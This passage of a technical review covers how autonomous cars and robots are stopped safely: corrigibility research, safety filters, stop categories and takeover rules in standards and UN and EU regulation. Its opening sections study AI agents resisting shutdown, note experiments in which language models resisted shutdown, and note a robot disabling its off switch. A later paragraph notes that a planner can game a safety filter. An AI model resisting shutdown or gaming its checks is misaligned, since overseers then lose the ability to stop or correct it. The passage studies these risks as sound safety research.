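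Another proposal removes the agent's preference for a longer run. Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* how Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, trained agents to compare only runs of equal length. The agents collected coins in gridworlds where pressing a button made the run longer. They learned to collect coins almost optimally at each length, without favouring long runs over short ones. Thorstad objects that such an agent keeps choosing the short run about as often as the long one, however many more coins the long one offers. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the approach does not ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as if it were certain.

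Thorstad also questions how hard the problem is. Thornley had proved that, under six conditions, an agent will prevent a shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome it expects without one. Thorstad replies that a shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about human preferences has a reason to comply. Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but he considers this weak evidence of how agents would respond when people clearly state the request and their reasons for it.

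His reply depends on the agent learning something from the request. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of the same information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both where the agent gets its information and how accurate its confidence is. A robot that can check an aisle with its own camera may therefore have less reason to wait for a supervisor, even if the camera misses someone.

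### Accepting a stop and stopping safely

None of these results helps a person stop a machine in time. The car in the first section's example would hit the obstacle even if its software were indifferent to being stopped, because the person would intervene too late, as the operator did in Tempe.

The theory does not make the stop itself safe either. Orseau and Armstrong's definition has to hold for any interruption policy, including one that cuts the power to an arm while it is holding a glass. *Core Safety Values* counts an off switch as functional if a human "off" command puts the agent into one of its off states, even if that only turns off the software of a car that is still rolling towards a junction. *Corrigibility Transformation* mentions stricter conditions that Carey and Everitt proposed in 2023. Under these, the agent must also keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when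 it would help, and the shutdown must do no harm.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open the related problem of scheduled interruptions. If a robot knows that someone will interrupt it at 2 am, it should arrange its work so that the interruption does little damage, but not resist it. They suggest that this may need a completely different solution, because their method teaches the agent to act as if no further interruption will come. A moving machine always has this problem, since a person may need to stop it at any moment.

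One possible approach is to require that every plan be safe to interrupt at each step, even if a stop is unlikely. A planner that otherwise plans as if nobody will stop it gains nothing by making stops less likely. The delivery robot would still take the short route if it could halt safely at any point on the way. If that route crossed a railway line, either the interruption policy would have to let the robot clear the tracks before halting, or the planner would have to choose the detour.

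## Safety filters that keep a way to stop

A plan is safe to interrupt if the machine always has a safe way to end it. Engineers usually enforce this with a safety filter, a component that checks each action a planner proposes and replaces it if it could leave the machine without a safe way to end the plan. The filter lets the machine start the next segment of a plan only if a safe continuation exists from the end of that segment. For a car, the continuation is normally a path on which it can stop without hitting anything.

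A safety filter reduces the need for a person to react quickly, because the machine has a safe stop ready before the person notices that something is wrong.

### How much free road a commitment needs

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and can brake at 5 m/s². In the worst case, it accelerates for the whole segment and only then brakes. With speed $v$, acceleration $a$, braking $b$ and a segment of length $T$, the free road it needs is

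$$D = vT+\tfrac{1}{2}aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

If the car commits to 0.5 s, it can travel 5.25 m and reach 11 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 12.1 m, so it needs 17.35 m of free road. If it commits to 2 s, it needs 43.6 m, with 24 m for travel before braking and 19.6 m for stopping.

| Commitment | Distance before braking | Speed when braking starts | Braking distance | Free road needed |
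|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.01 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.4 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.25 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 17.35 m |
| 1 s | 11 m | 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 25.4 m |
| 2 s | 24 m | 14 m/s | 19.6 m | 43.6 m |
| 2.5 s | 31.25 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 53.75 m |

With a longer commitment, the car travels further before it can brake, and it may also be going faster by then. If its only protection were a person who needs 2.5 s to intervene, the car would need almost 54 m to stop.

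The calculation also gives the longest commitment that a given space allows. With 30 m of free road, this car can commit to about 1.27 s. It could commit to 2 s if the filter checked the planned movement instead of the worst possible one and the plan kept the speed at 10 m/s. By the same calculation, a robot arm's gripper that moves at a steady 0.5 m/s for half a second and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 27.5 cm of space.

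All these distances assume the road stays clear until the car has stopped, so the filter also has to predict where other road users could go in that time.

### Predicting every lawful movement

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) describe a filter for automated cars that they developed at the Technical University of Munich. It sits between the planner and the controller that steers and brakes, and it can work with any planner. It aims for "legal safety", meaning the car must not collide with anyone as long as other road users obey traffic rules. The car could still be in a crash, for example if another driver ran into the back of it.

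Koschi's *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (2021) explains why the filter considers lawful movements. Many planners predict only what others are most likely to do, such as continuing at the same speed, so they can miss a sudden swerve. A filter that allowed for every physically possible movement would be too cautious to let the car pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because that vehicle could always cross the centre line. Lawful movements still include dangerous ones, such as emergency braking, full acceleration and rapid lane changes.

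The filter starts with the positions and speeds each road user could have, given sensor error. It computes every position the road user could reach within limits on speed and acceleration, then removes those that would require breaking a traffic rule.

These sets of positions grow quickly. If another car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², its possible positions cover a stretch of 1.25 m after half a second, 5 m after one second and 20 m after two seconds. That last stretch runs from 10 to 30 m ahead of where the car started, though a speed limit of 50 km/h reduces the furthest position to about 26 m. Because of this growth, the end of a plan that lasts several seconds often conflicts with some lawful movement, so the filter checks only a short first part of the plan and looks for a safe way to stop from there.

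Some features of the filter address errors like those in Tempe. When an object's type is uncertain, the filter can predict its movements for every possible type at once, whereas Uber's software relied on a single classification. If a parked van hides part of the road, Koschi's method adds imaginary road users wherever a relevant one could be hidden. The prediction also adapts when a road user breaks a rule.

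### Finding a safe continuation and switching to it

In each cycle, the filter receives a new plan and computes where the car could go without entering any of the predicted sets. It then chooses a corridor through this area, such as behind or past a cyclist, and calculates a fail-safe trajectory within it. This trajectory must join smoothly onto the first part of the plan, avoid other road users whatever lawful movements they make, and bring the car to a standstill somewhere it may stop, which excludes junctions.

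The filter must finish before the new plan is due to start. In the Munich tests, the filter took 177 milliseconds on average, and a new plan was due every 0.6 seconds. If the filter finds a fail-safe trajectory in time, the car starts the new plan. Otherwise, the car continues with the last plan that passed. If no later plan passes before the checked part of that plan runs out, the car follows that plan's fail-safe trajectory to a stop. A slow computer therefore makes the car stop more often but does not make it follow an unchecked plan.

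Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, argue by induction that a car stays safe if it always follows a plan with a safe ending. The car begins at a standstill, which they count as safe. At every later cycle, it either starts a new plan with a safe ending or continues an old plan that has one. So if one cycle begins safely, the next one does too.

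The argument holds only if every fail-safe trajectory ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. Pek and Althoff point out that otherwise a collision could be unavoidable just after the plan ends. The earlier planner in Magdici and Althoff's *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* also keeps an emergency manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop.

Pek and Althoff start the fail-safe trajectory at the last moment when it can still succeed. This interferes with the planner as little as possible but leaves little margin for error. They allow 0.3 s for the brakes to respond. If the brakes took 0.5 s, a car travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) would go 2.8 m farther than calculated before it began to slow.

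A person's stop command could also trigger the fail-safe trajectory. If a passenger presses stop halfway through a left turn, braking at once could leave the car in front of oncoming traffic. The fail-safe trajectory would either stop the car before the junction or take it across. The passenger would wait slightly longer for the car to stop, but she would not need to know where stopping was safe.

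### Tests with real traffic and a reckless planner

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues recorded real traffic with a BMW 7 Series and applied the filter to the recordings afterwards. In one recording, the car had to turn left across a cycle lane and a stream of oncoming vehicles. The filter accepted the plans for the first few cycles, then found that the car might meet an oncoming vehicle before a cyclist had cleared the way. The car therefore followed its fail-safe trajectory and stopped before the junction. Once the cyclist had passed, a new plan succeeded and the car completed the turn.

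In another recording, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked along the pavement, then crossed in front of the car. The first fail-safe trajectory kept the car behind him. The next three plans would have hit him, so the filter rejected them and the car slowed down. However, the researchers had relaxed the rules for this pedestrian in advance so that his predicted movements included crossing the road. Without that change, the first fail-safe trajectory might not have left enough room.

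They repeated both tests with a planner that ignored all other traffic. The filter still prevented collisions, although the car braked harder at the junction, at up to 6 m/s². In the pedestrian test, the car averaged 6.36 m/s with this planner and 6.09 m/s with an ordinary one. Safety therefore depended on the filter, but using this planner did not make the car slow or unsafe in these tests.

The people in the recordings could not respond to the simulated car. A real driver might have braked when the simulated car hesitated at the junction, or lost patience and overtaken it.

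Pek and Althoff also carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW on a test route. In one, the planner chose random speeds, swung the car from side to side and accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to it. The filter stopped the BMW just short of the foam car. In others, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that had cut in and braked, and swerved around a foam pedestrian. The car stayed safe in every experiment. These trials show that a real car can follow the fail-safe trajectories, but the traffic was simpler than in the recordings.

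### Other ways to correct a plan

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems, uses two controllers. A complex controller runs the machine as long as it stays in states from which a simpler, well-understood controller could keep it safe. When the machine is about to leave those states, the simple controller takes over. This lets engineers improve or replace the complex controller without proving that it is safe.

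The predictive safety filter of Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger changes the proposed action instead of switching controllers. It uses the same kind of conditions as model-predictive control, including an end set in which the machine can remain safe. Its cost, however, is the distance between the action it allows, $u_0$, and the action the planner proposed, $u_{\text{prop}}$:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0-u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 .$$

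The remaining actions, $u_1$ to $u_{N-1}$, form the backup plan.

Suppose the car from the first example has 17 m of free road and its planner commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for half a second. Accelerating and then stopping would take 17.35 m. A predictive safety filter would reduce the acceleration to about 1.7 m/s², the highest value that still leaves room to stop. A Simplex system would switch to its simple controller, which might brake. The Munich filter would reject the plan, and the car would continue with the previous one.

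The predictive filter changes the car's motion least, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. A simple controller that only brakes is easier to verify, although braking may be the wrong response on a level crossing.

### Spills and other harms that are hard to measure

A filter can calculate whether two cars will overlap, but it is much harder to write down the positions and speeds at which a robot will spill a bag of sweets. The spill may become unavoidable before any sweets leave the bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) addresses such harms with a filter that learns to recognise failures from camera images.

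They begin with an established method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A function $\ell(s)$ is positive when state $s$ is safe and negative when the failure has happened. The method computes a safety value

$$V(s)=\min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows if the robot takes action $a$. The maximum means that the robot takes the safest action available, and the minimum keeps the worst value along the way. If $V(s)$ is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. States with a negative value therefore correspond to inevitable collision states, but for any kind of failure.

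Suppose a robot is holding an open bag of sweets and $\ell$ is 0.8. A gentle lift leads to a state with a safety value of 0.5, while a quick pull leads to one with a value of −1. The current safety value is 0.5 because the robot can still choose the gentle lift. Just after a quick pull, all the sweets may still be in the bag, so $\ell$ could be 0.3. But if every further action leads to a spill, the safety value is already −1.

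Nakamura and colleagues learn both functions the calculation needs. A world model replaces $f$, and a classifier trained on images labelled safe or unsafe replaces $\ell$. A reinforcement learning program then estimates the safety value using the world model's predictions. The robot does not need to spill another bag for each attempt, but its training data must include enough varied movement and enough failures for the world model to predict both.

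While the safety value is positive, the robot follows its ordinary policy or a person's remote commands. When the value reaches zero, the filter takes over and chooses the action with the highest safety value. In practice, the filter needs to act slightly earlier, because once the value is negative, the robot can no longer avoid the failure.

The filter's safety monitor achieved an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. In tests, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a policy that had learned by imitation, so about 36 of every 100 failures would have remained. That reduction is useful when a robot is handling a bag of sweets, but it is far too small for a machine that could kill someone.

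They also tested the filter on a Franka robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. A person controlled the arm remotely and could grasp, move and pull up the bag freely, while the filter corrected movements that would have caused a spill. The filter also worked with bags of unfamiliar colours and against a different background. This suggests that it had learned more than the appearance of one bag, but bags of sweets behave much the same whatever their colour.

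#### Failures that lie far ahead

To make learning practical, the program gives less weight to distant failures. It does this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

Discounting can hide a failure that is certain but still some way off. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 in every state until the failure and −1 from then on. If the failure is $n$ steps away and nothing can prevent it, the discounted value is $1-2\gamma^n$. With a discount factor of 0.95, this value is positive once the failure is 14 or more steps away, so the filter would treat the state as safe. With a factor of 0.99, the failure must be at least 69 steps away for that to happen. A factor close to 1 therefore gives a more reliable warning, though it usually makes learning slower.

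The world model also limits how far ahead the filter can predict. In a simulated driving task, the researchers capped each imagined run at 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the training data.

#### What to do in unfamiliar situations

Even a perfectly computed safety value is only as reliable as the world model and classifier it depends on. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can only try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". If its training data contains no glass objects, the robot may predict that a glass will bounce.

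*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a later paper by Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Its filter compares the predictions of several models. If they differ too much, it steers the robot away from the situation, as it would from a spill.

A filter that includes uncertainty in the safety value is more practical for a moving machine than a rule to halt whenever the model is uncertain. Under that rule, a car may have to stop in an unfamiliar situation, whereas the filter can turn it back earlier, while the model's predictions are still reliable. However, models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, in which case they agree and the filter detects no uncertainty.

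### Learning which actions can be undone

A robot can also learn which actions are irreversible without anyone labelling them. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues train a network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If a glass breaks during a run, the whole glass always comes before the broken one, so the order is easy to predict. If a robot often moves a cup back and forth between two places, either position could come first. The agent treats a change as irreversible when the network gives one order a high probability, and a filter can reject the actions that cause such changes.

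This could help a planner recognise the irreversible actions that Parmar wants a person to confirm. But the order of events is only indirect evidence, since opening a door looks irreversible if the robot never closes it. Many irreversible actions are also harmless or necessary, such as cutting bread, and the network can't judge how much harm an action would do.

### Wrong assumptions about the road

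A filter can be mathematically correct and still fail because it assumes something false. For example, Pek and Althoff's settings let their own car brake at up to 4 m/s² and assume that other vehicles brake at no more than 5 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 13.9 m/s and the car behind takes 0.3 s to start braking, their formula for a safe following distance gives

$$\frac{13.9^2}{2\times4}-\frac{13.9^2}{2\times5}+0.3\times13.9\approx 9.0\ \text{m}.$$

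If the car in front actually brakes at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 16.2 m. A car that follows at 9 m would hit it at about 27 km/h, even though every check passed. The filter could assume harder braking, but then it would have to keep a longer gap in all traffic.

Assumptions about the car itself matter as much. In the first example, the filter approves a half-second commitment if the car has 17.35 m of free road and can brake at 5 m/s². If ice reduces the braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 35.5 m and reaches the end of the free road at about 31 km/h.

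Undetected objects are a more basic problem. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects each obstacle as soon as it comes into view. A filter that relied on the same tracking as Cruise's robotaxi would probably have approved its pullover, because it would not have predicted a person in front of the car. To block the pullover, the filter would have needed separate evidence, such as a signal from a contact sensor under the car.

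### Filters that repeat the planner's mistake

A filter adds much less protection if it relies on the same model as the planner. Suppose a planner chooses a dangerous plan once in 1,000 decisions because its model wrongly predicts that the plan is safe. If a filter with its own sensors and model misses one in 100 of these plans, a dangerous plan gets through once in 100,000 decisions. If the filter uses the planner's model, it makes the same wrong prediction, and a dangerous plan still gets through once in 1,000.

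Wang and colleagues call this common-mode failure and trace it to shared representations and shared training data. Two nominally separate networks may therefore still fail together. In the tests of the latent safety filter, the robot followed an imitation policy or a person, neither of which planned with the filter's world model. The filter would be less independent of a planner that already uses that world model.

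A filter that uses the same model as the planner can still help, because the planner may not use everything the model predicts. For example, the planner's score in V-JEPA 2-AC does not separately penalise dropping an object. A filter could recognise a drop from the same predicted features and reject the action, as long as the model predicts the drop correctly.

A planner that can submit new plans until one passes will tend to find plans that the filter wrongly accepts, just as it exploits errors in its own model. An attacker can also target the filter, and *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* warns that a confident but wrong prediction can make an unsafe action appear certified.

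### Needless interventions

The Munich filter's caution can be inconvenient, and Pek and Althoff measured how often it would intervene. A person drove a BMW four times along a 17 km route in and near Munich in afternoon traffic. The researchers then applied the filter to the recordings as if the driver were the planner. In the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks succeeded and 101 failed, or 1.64 per cent. They examined each failure by hand:

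| Reason for the intervention | Number of checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| Uncertain information about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | no |
| Software failed to find an existing trajectory | 14 | no |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | no |

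Just over half of the interventions were therefore unnecessary. The largest group arose because the software lacked information about who had priority, so better maps and rules could prevent many of them. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and reduced the car's speed by 30 per cent. A driver close behind might have noticed, although Pek and Althoff think that passengers hardly would have.

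The justified interventions also have a drawback. Drivers often follow more closely than the filter allows, so a car that keeps the full distance may encourage other drivers to move into the gap ahead. The car then has to slow down again to restore the distance.

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the immediate and later consequences of each action by an agent that operates a computer. It compares these predictions with written safety policies and sends risky actions back for revision. Compliance with the policies rose from 87 to 99 per cent of tasks on one benchmark and from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent on another. However, smaller models without extra training often rejected reasonable actions as too risky.

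### When no safe continuation exists

The induction argument applies only if the car starts in a safe state. A parked car meets this condition, but a car that a person is driving may not. If the driver switches on the automation while following a lorry too closely, the filter has no earlier fail-safe trajectory and may not find a new one. It should not take control until the driver has increased the distance, or it should at least increase the distance first.

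Another road user can also make the planned continuation unsafe after the car has started moving. If someone runs into the road in a way that the prediction excluded, the latest fail-safe trajectory may lead straight into her path. Under legal safety, she would be responsible because she broke the rule, but the car could still hit her.

Koschi compares legal safety with other definitions of safety. Passive safety requires only that the car be stationary when a collision happens. This suits a slow robot in a corridor, but a car that stops abruptly on a fast road can meet this definition while leaving the driver behind no time to brake. Under responsibility-sensitive safety, the car keeps set distances and responds in set ways when others come too close. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues object that the car may still cause an accident if others do not behave as that model expects. Their own definition,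 legal safety, has a similar weakness when others break the law.

A car therefore also needs a rule for reducing harm when it can no longer prevent a collision, such as the emergency braking that Uber allowed after the Tempe crash. If a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² over the last 5 m before an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s, with half the energy it would have had without braking. The filter can start this braking as soon as its search fails, without waiting for a person to decide.

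## Stop functions and takeover times in robot and vehicle rules

Making a car brake when its safety filter finds no safe continuation is a design choice. Standards and laws require many robots and vehicles to have some means of stopping, but they differ in what a stop must achieve, and few set a time within which it must happen.

### Three ways to stop a robot

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, uses all three:

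| Category | What the machine does | Use on Universal Robots' arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cuts the power at once | a fault, or a movement beyond a safety limit |
| 1 | brakes under control, then cuts the power | emergency stop |
| 2 | brakes under control and keeps the power on | safeguard stop, for example when someone enters a monitored area |

A category 0 stop is the most direct but not always the safest. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, it makes each joint brake as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas a category 1 stop keeps the arm on that path. An arm that leaves its path while reaching around a shelf could hit the shelf. A category 2 stop suits an arm that must keep holding a heavy part.

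A category 1 stop depends on controlled braking, which can fail. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of the documentation for its motor drives, warns that the braking phase is not safety-relevant. If the braking fails and a timer cuts the power half a second after the stop command, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre in that time, so people need to be at least that far away.

### How distance limits reaction time

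ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, lets people work near a moving robot without a fence under certain conditions. One method is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too short. The 2025 revision moved this rule from a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, into part 2 of ISO 10218, according to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy.

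With constant speeds, the smallest permitted distance is

$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r .$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot moves towards her at speed $v_r$. The reaction time $T_r$ runs from the moment a sensor could detect her to the moment the robot starts braking, and the stopping time $T_s$ runs from there to standstill. If the robot's speed is 1 m/s, its reaction time 0.1 s and its stopping time 0.4 s, the terms are:

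| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $v_h(T_r+T_s)$ | distance the person walks until the robot stands still | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m |
| $v_rT_r$ | distance the robot moves before it starts braking | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
| $S_s$ | distance the robot moves while braking | 0.2 m |
| $C$ | how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor |
| $Z_d$, $Z_r$ | errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | depend on the equipment |

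The robot therefore needs 1.1 m plus the last three margins. The 1.6 m/s walking speed is what ISO/TS 15066 prescribes when the sensors do not measure the person's speed. The formula assumes that she keeps walking towards the robot without noticing it, so it does not include her reaction time.

Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 m to the distance, because the person and the robot are both still moving. An extra half second adds 1.3 m, which raises the total to 2.4 m. The robot arm that executes actions in chunks could take 0.6 s to respond to a hand, about half a second longer than a sensor wired to the brakes. If the stop depended on a supervisor who needs 2.5 s to press a button, the distance would grow by 6.5 m, for a total of 7.6 m, which is more than most workshops could spare.

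If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s, the same brakes stop it in 0.2 s and 5 cm, and the total distance falls from 1.1 m to 0.58 m. A robot can therefore keep working as someone approaches, provided it slows down in time.

ISO 10218 also permits power and force limiting, which allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike. For a hand caught against a surface, ISO/TS 15066 set the limit at 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg. Such limits protect people from a slow, blunt arm but not from a knife held in its gripper.

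ISO (2025) covers only industrial settings. It excludes applications that the public or non-working adults can access, so a robot that clears tables in a café needs other rules.

### Why the stop has to bypass the planner

ABB's *What is an emergency stop?*, from the manual for one of its industrial arms, describes the emergency stop as a state that overrides all other robot controls. The stop cuts drive power and lasts until someone resets it by hand. Until then, a planner cannot carry out a movement, even if it has computed a better one.

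As with the arm that executes actions in chunks, a stop command sent through the planner would take effect later, adding to $T_r$, and would rely on software that may have failed.

It would also be very hard to show that a learned planner stops reliably enough. Universal Robots' safety functions are certified to performance level d, which in ISO's scheme means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show that rate by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 340 years with one robot, and might have to repeat the test after retraining the network. For a stop circuit, engineers can instead calculate the failure rate from the records of its relays and switches, and add a second channel in case the first fails.

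A planner can still handle ordinary stops, such as pausing at the end of a task. It can also slow the robot early so that the safety stop is rarely needed.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A robot on two legs has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, can make it collapse. A 60 kg robot walking at 1 m/s has 30 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m when it collapses, the fall releases about 410 joules, nearly fourteen times as much, which makes the fall a larger hazard to anyone beside the robot than the walking was.

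A category 2 stop keeps a legged robot standing only while its balance controller works. The stop therefore cannot bypass all the software, and the balance controller becomes part of the safety function. A category 1 stop in which the robot sits or kneels before the power goes off would be better, although that takes time and needs flat ground. The separation distance should also include the length of the fall, because a robot 1.7 m tall that topples forwards can hit someone 1.1 m away even if its feet stopped in time.

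ISO is developing a new standard for self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1. According to its proposal, companies already use these robots, but the standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address their hazards. Development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a parts supplier that takes part in the work. By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee draft stage, so its requirements can still change. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes it as covering legged, wheeled and other self-balancing robots in industrial environments, so it would not apply to a humanoid robot in a home.

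### UN Regulation No. 157 and the ten-second handover

UN Regulation No. 157 has applied since 2021 to cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver watching the road. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later version raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The driver must remain available to take over when the car issues a transition demand, a warning that must escalate within four seconds.

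If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began, although it may start at once after a severe failure. During the manoeuvre the car slows in its lane, or may change lanes where the newer version permits this, and it should normally decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m in the ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at that rate. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must make the demand early enough to stop beforehand, which at this speed means more than half a kilometre away.

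Ten seconds is far longer than the 2.72 s average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found, although one group in their collection averaged almost 20 s. The driver also doesn't have to deal with a sudden hazard during those ten seconds, because the car must keep driving until she takes over or it has stopped.

The regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre when a sudden hazard appears and braking at less than 5 m/s² could no longer avoid a collision. The car must brake as hard as necessary, up to its full capability, and may also swerve. By contrast, Uber's software in Tempe held back its braking when the situation became an emergency.

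The original regulation also specifies how quickly the car must react when another vehicle cuts in. The car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of intrusion exceeds

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6}+0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, in metres per second. This is the intervention-time condition from the first section, rearranged, with braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.35 s. If the car is closing at 10 m/s, it must avoid any collision that is more than 1.18 s away. A person who needs 2.5 s would require 3.33 s, so the regulation leaves this case to the machine.

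After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the system switches off, and the car may not move again without manual input. Cruise's robotaxi had no such restriction after its collision. It was outside the scope of this regulation, which is written for cars with someone in the driver's seat.

### The 2026 UN rules for automated driving systems

In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two similar sets of rules that also cover cars without a driver. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries with other systems, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

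Neither adoption made the rules binding at once. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect when that period ends, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead put entry into force about a month away. The global regulation has no legal effect on manufacturers until a country puts it into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

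The rules require a driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, present a safety case (a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), and monitor and report on its vehicles in use. A session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

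Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected that the draft's comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The objection is reasonable for takeover times, because two manufacturers could defend different values in their safety cases. But a fixed takeover time set for motorways may be wrong for a delivery vehicle moving at walking pace.

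The new rules distinguish systems that may hand over to a person, the fallback user, from systems that never rely on one. If a fallback user does not respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", meaning a stable stop. The rules do not specify how the vehicle reaches this condition or where it stops, according to a proposed guidance text summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under that guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, for example in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space.

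Much about the handover rules remains unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group for a UNECE meeting in October 2026. Under these proposals, the vehicle would stop by itself whenever too little time remains for a safe handover, and would abandon a handover if the user is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out. The system would also take back control if the vehicle becomes unsafe while the user is taking over.

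The United Kingdom asked what a vehicle must do after it stops, and suggested possible requirements for when expected remote support does not arrive, a problem Waymo's cars faced in the San Francisco blackout. Regulation No. 185 mentions remote functions 19 times, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, but defines only remote termination, which disables the automated driving. Japan proposed examining systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, because investigators may be unable to determine why such a model acted as it did. These are proposals, and the countries have given themselves until January 2029 to draft amendments.

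According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, China's standard GB 44721:2026 requires a car to try to stop at the roadside if its fallback user fails to take over. The car may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Nobody can then reactivate the automated driving until the car has been switched off and restarted.

### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to override its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", so a switch that simply cuts the power to a walking robot would not be enough. Providers must also make supervisors aware that they may rely too much on the system. The article does not specify how many seconds a supervisor should have to intervene, or what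 counts as a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

Article 14 also covers fewer robots and vehicles than its wording suggests. It does not apply directly to cars, because the AI Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle legislation. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation, which already include *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) on approving fully automated vehicles. Under the political agreement behind the 2026 amendments, machinery was to be treated similarly, with the Commission adding AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Article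 14 would then probably apply to industrial robots only indirectly.

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Machinery whose control system can change its own behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The first requirement limits what OWASP calls functionality and permissions. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks.

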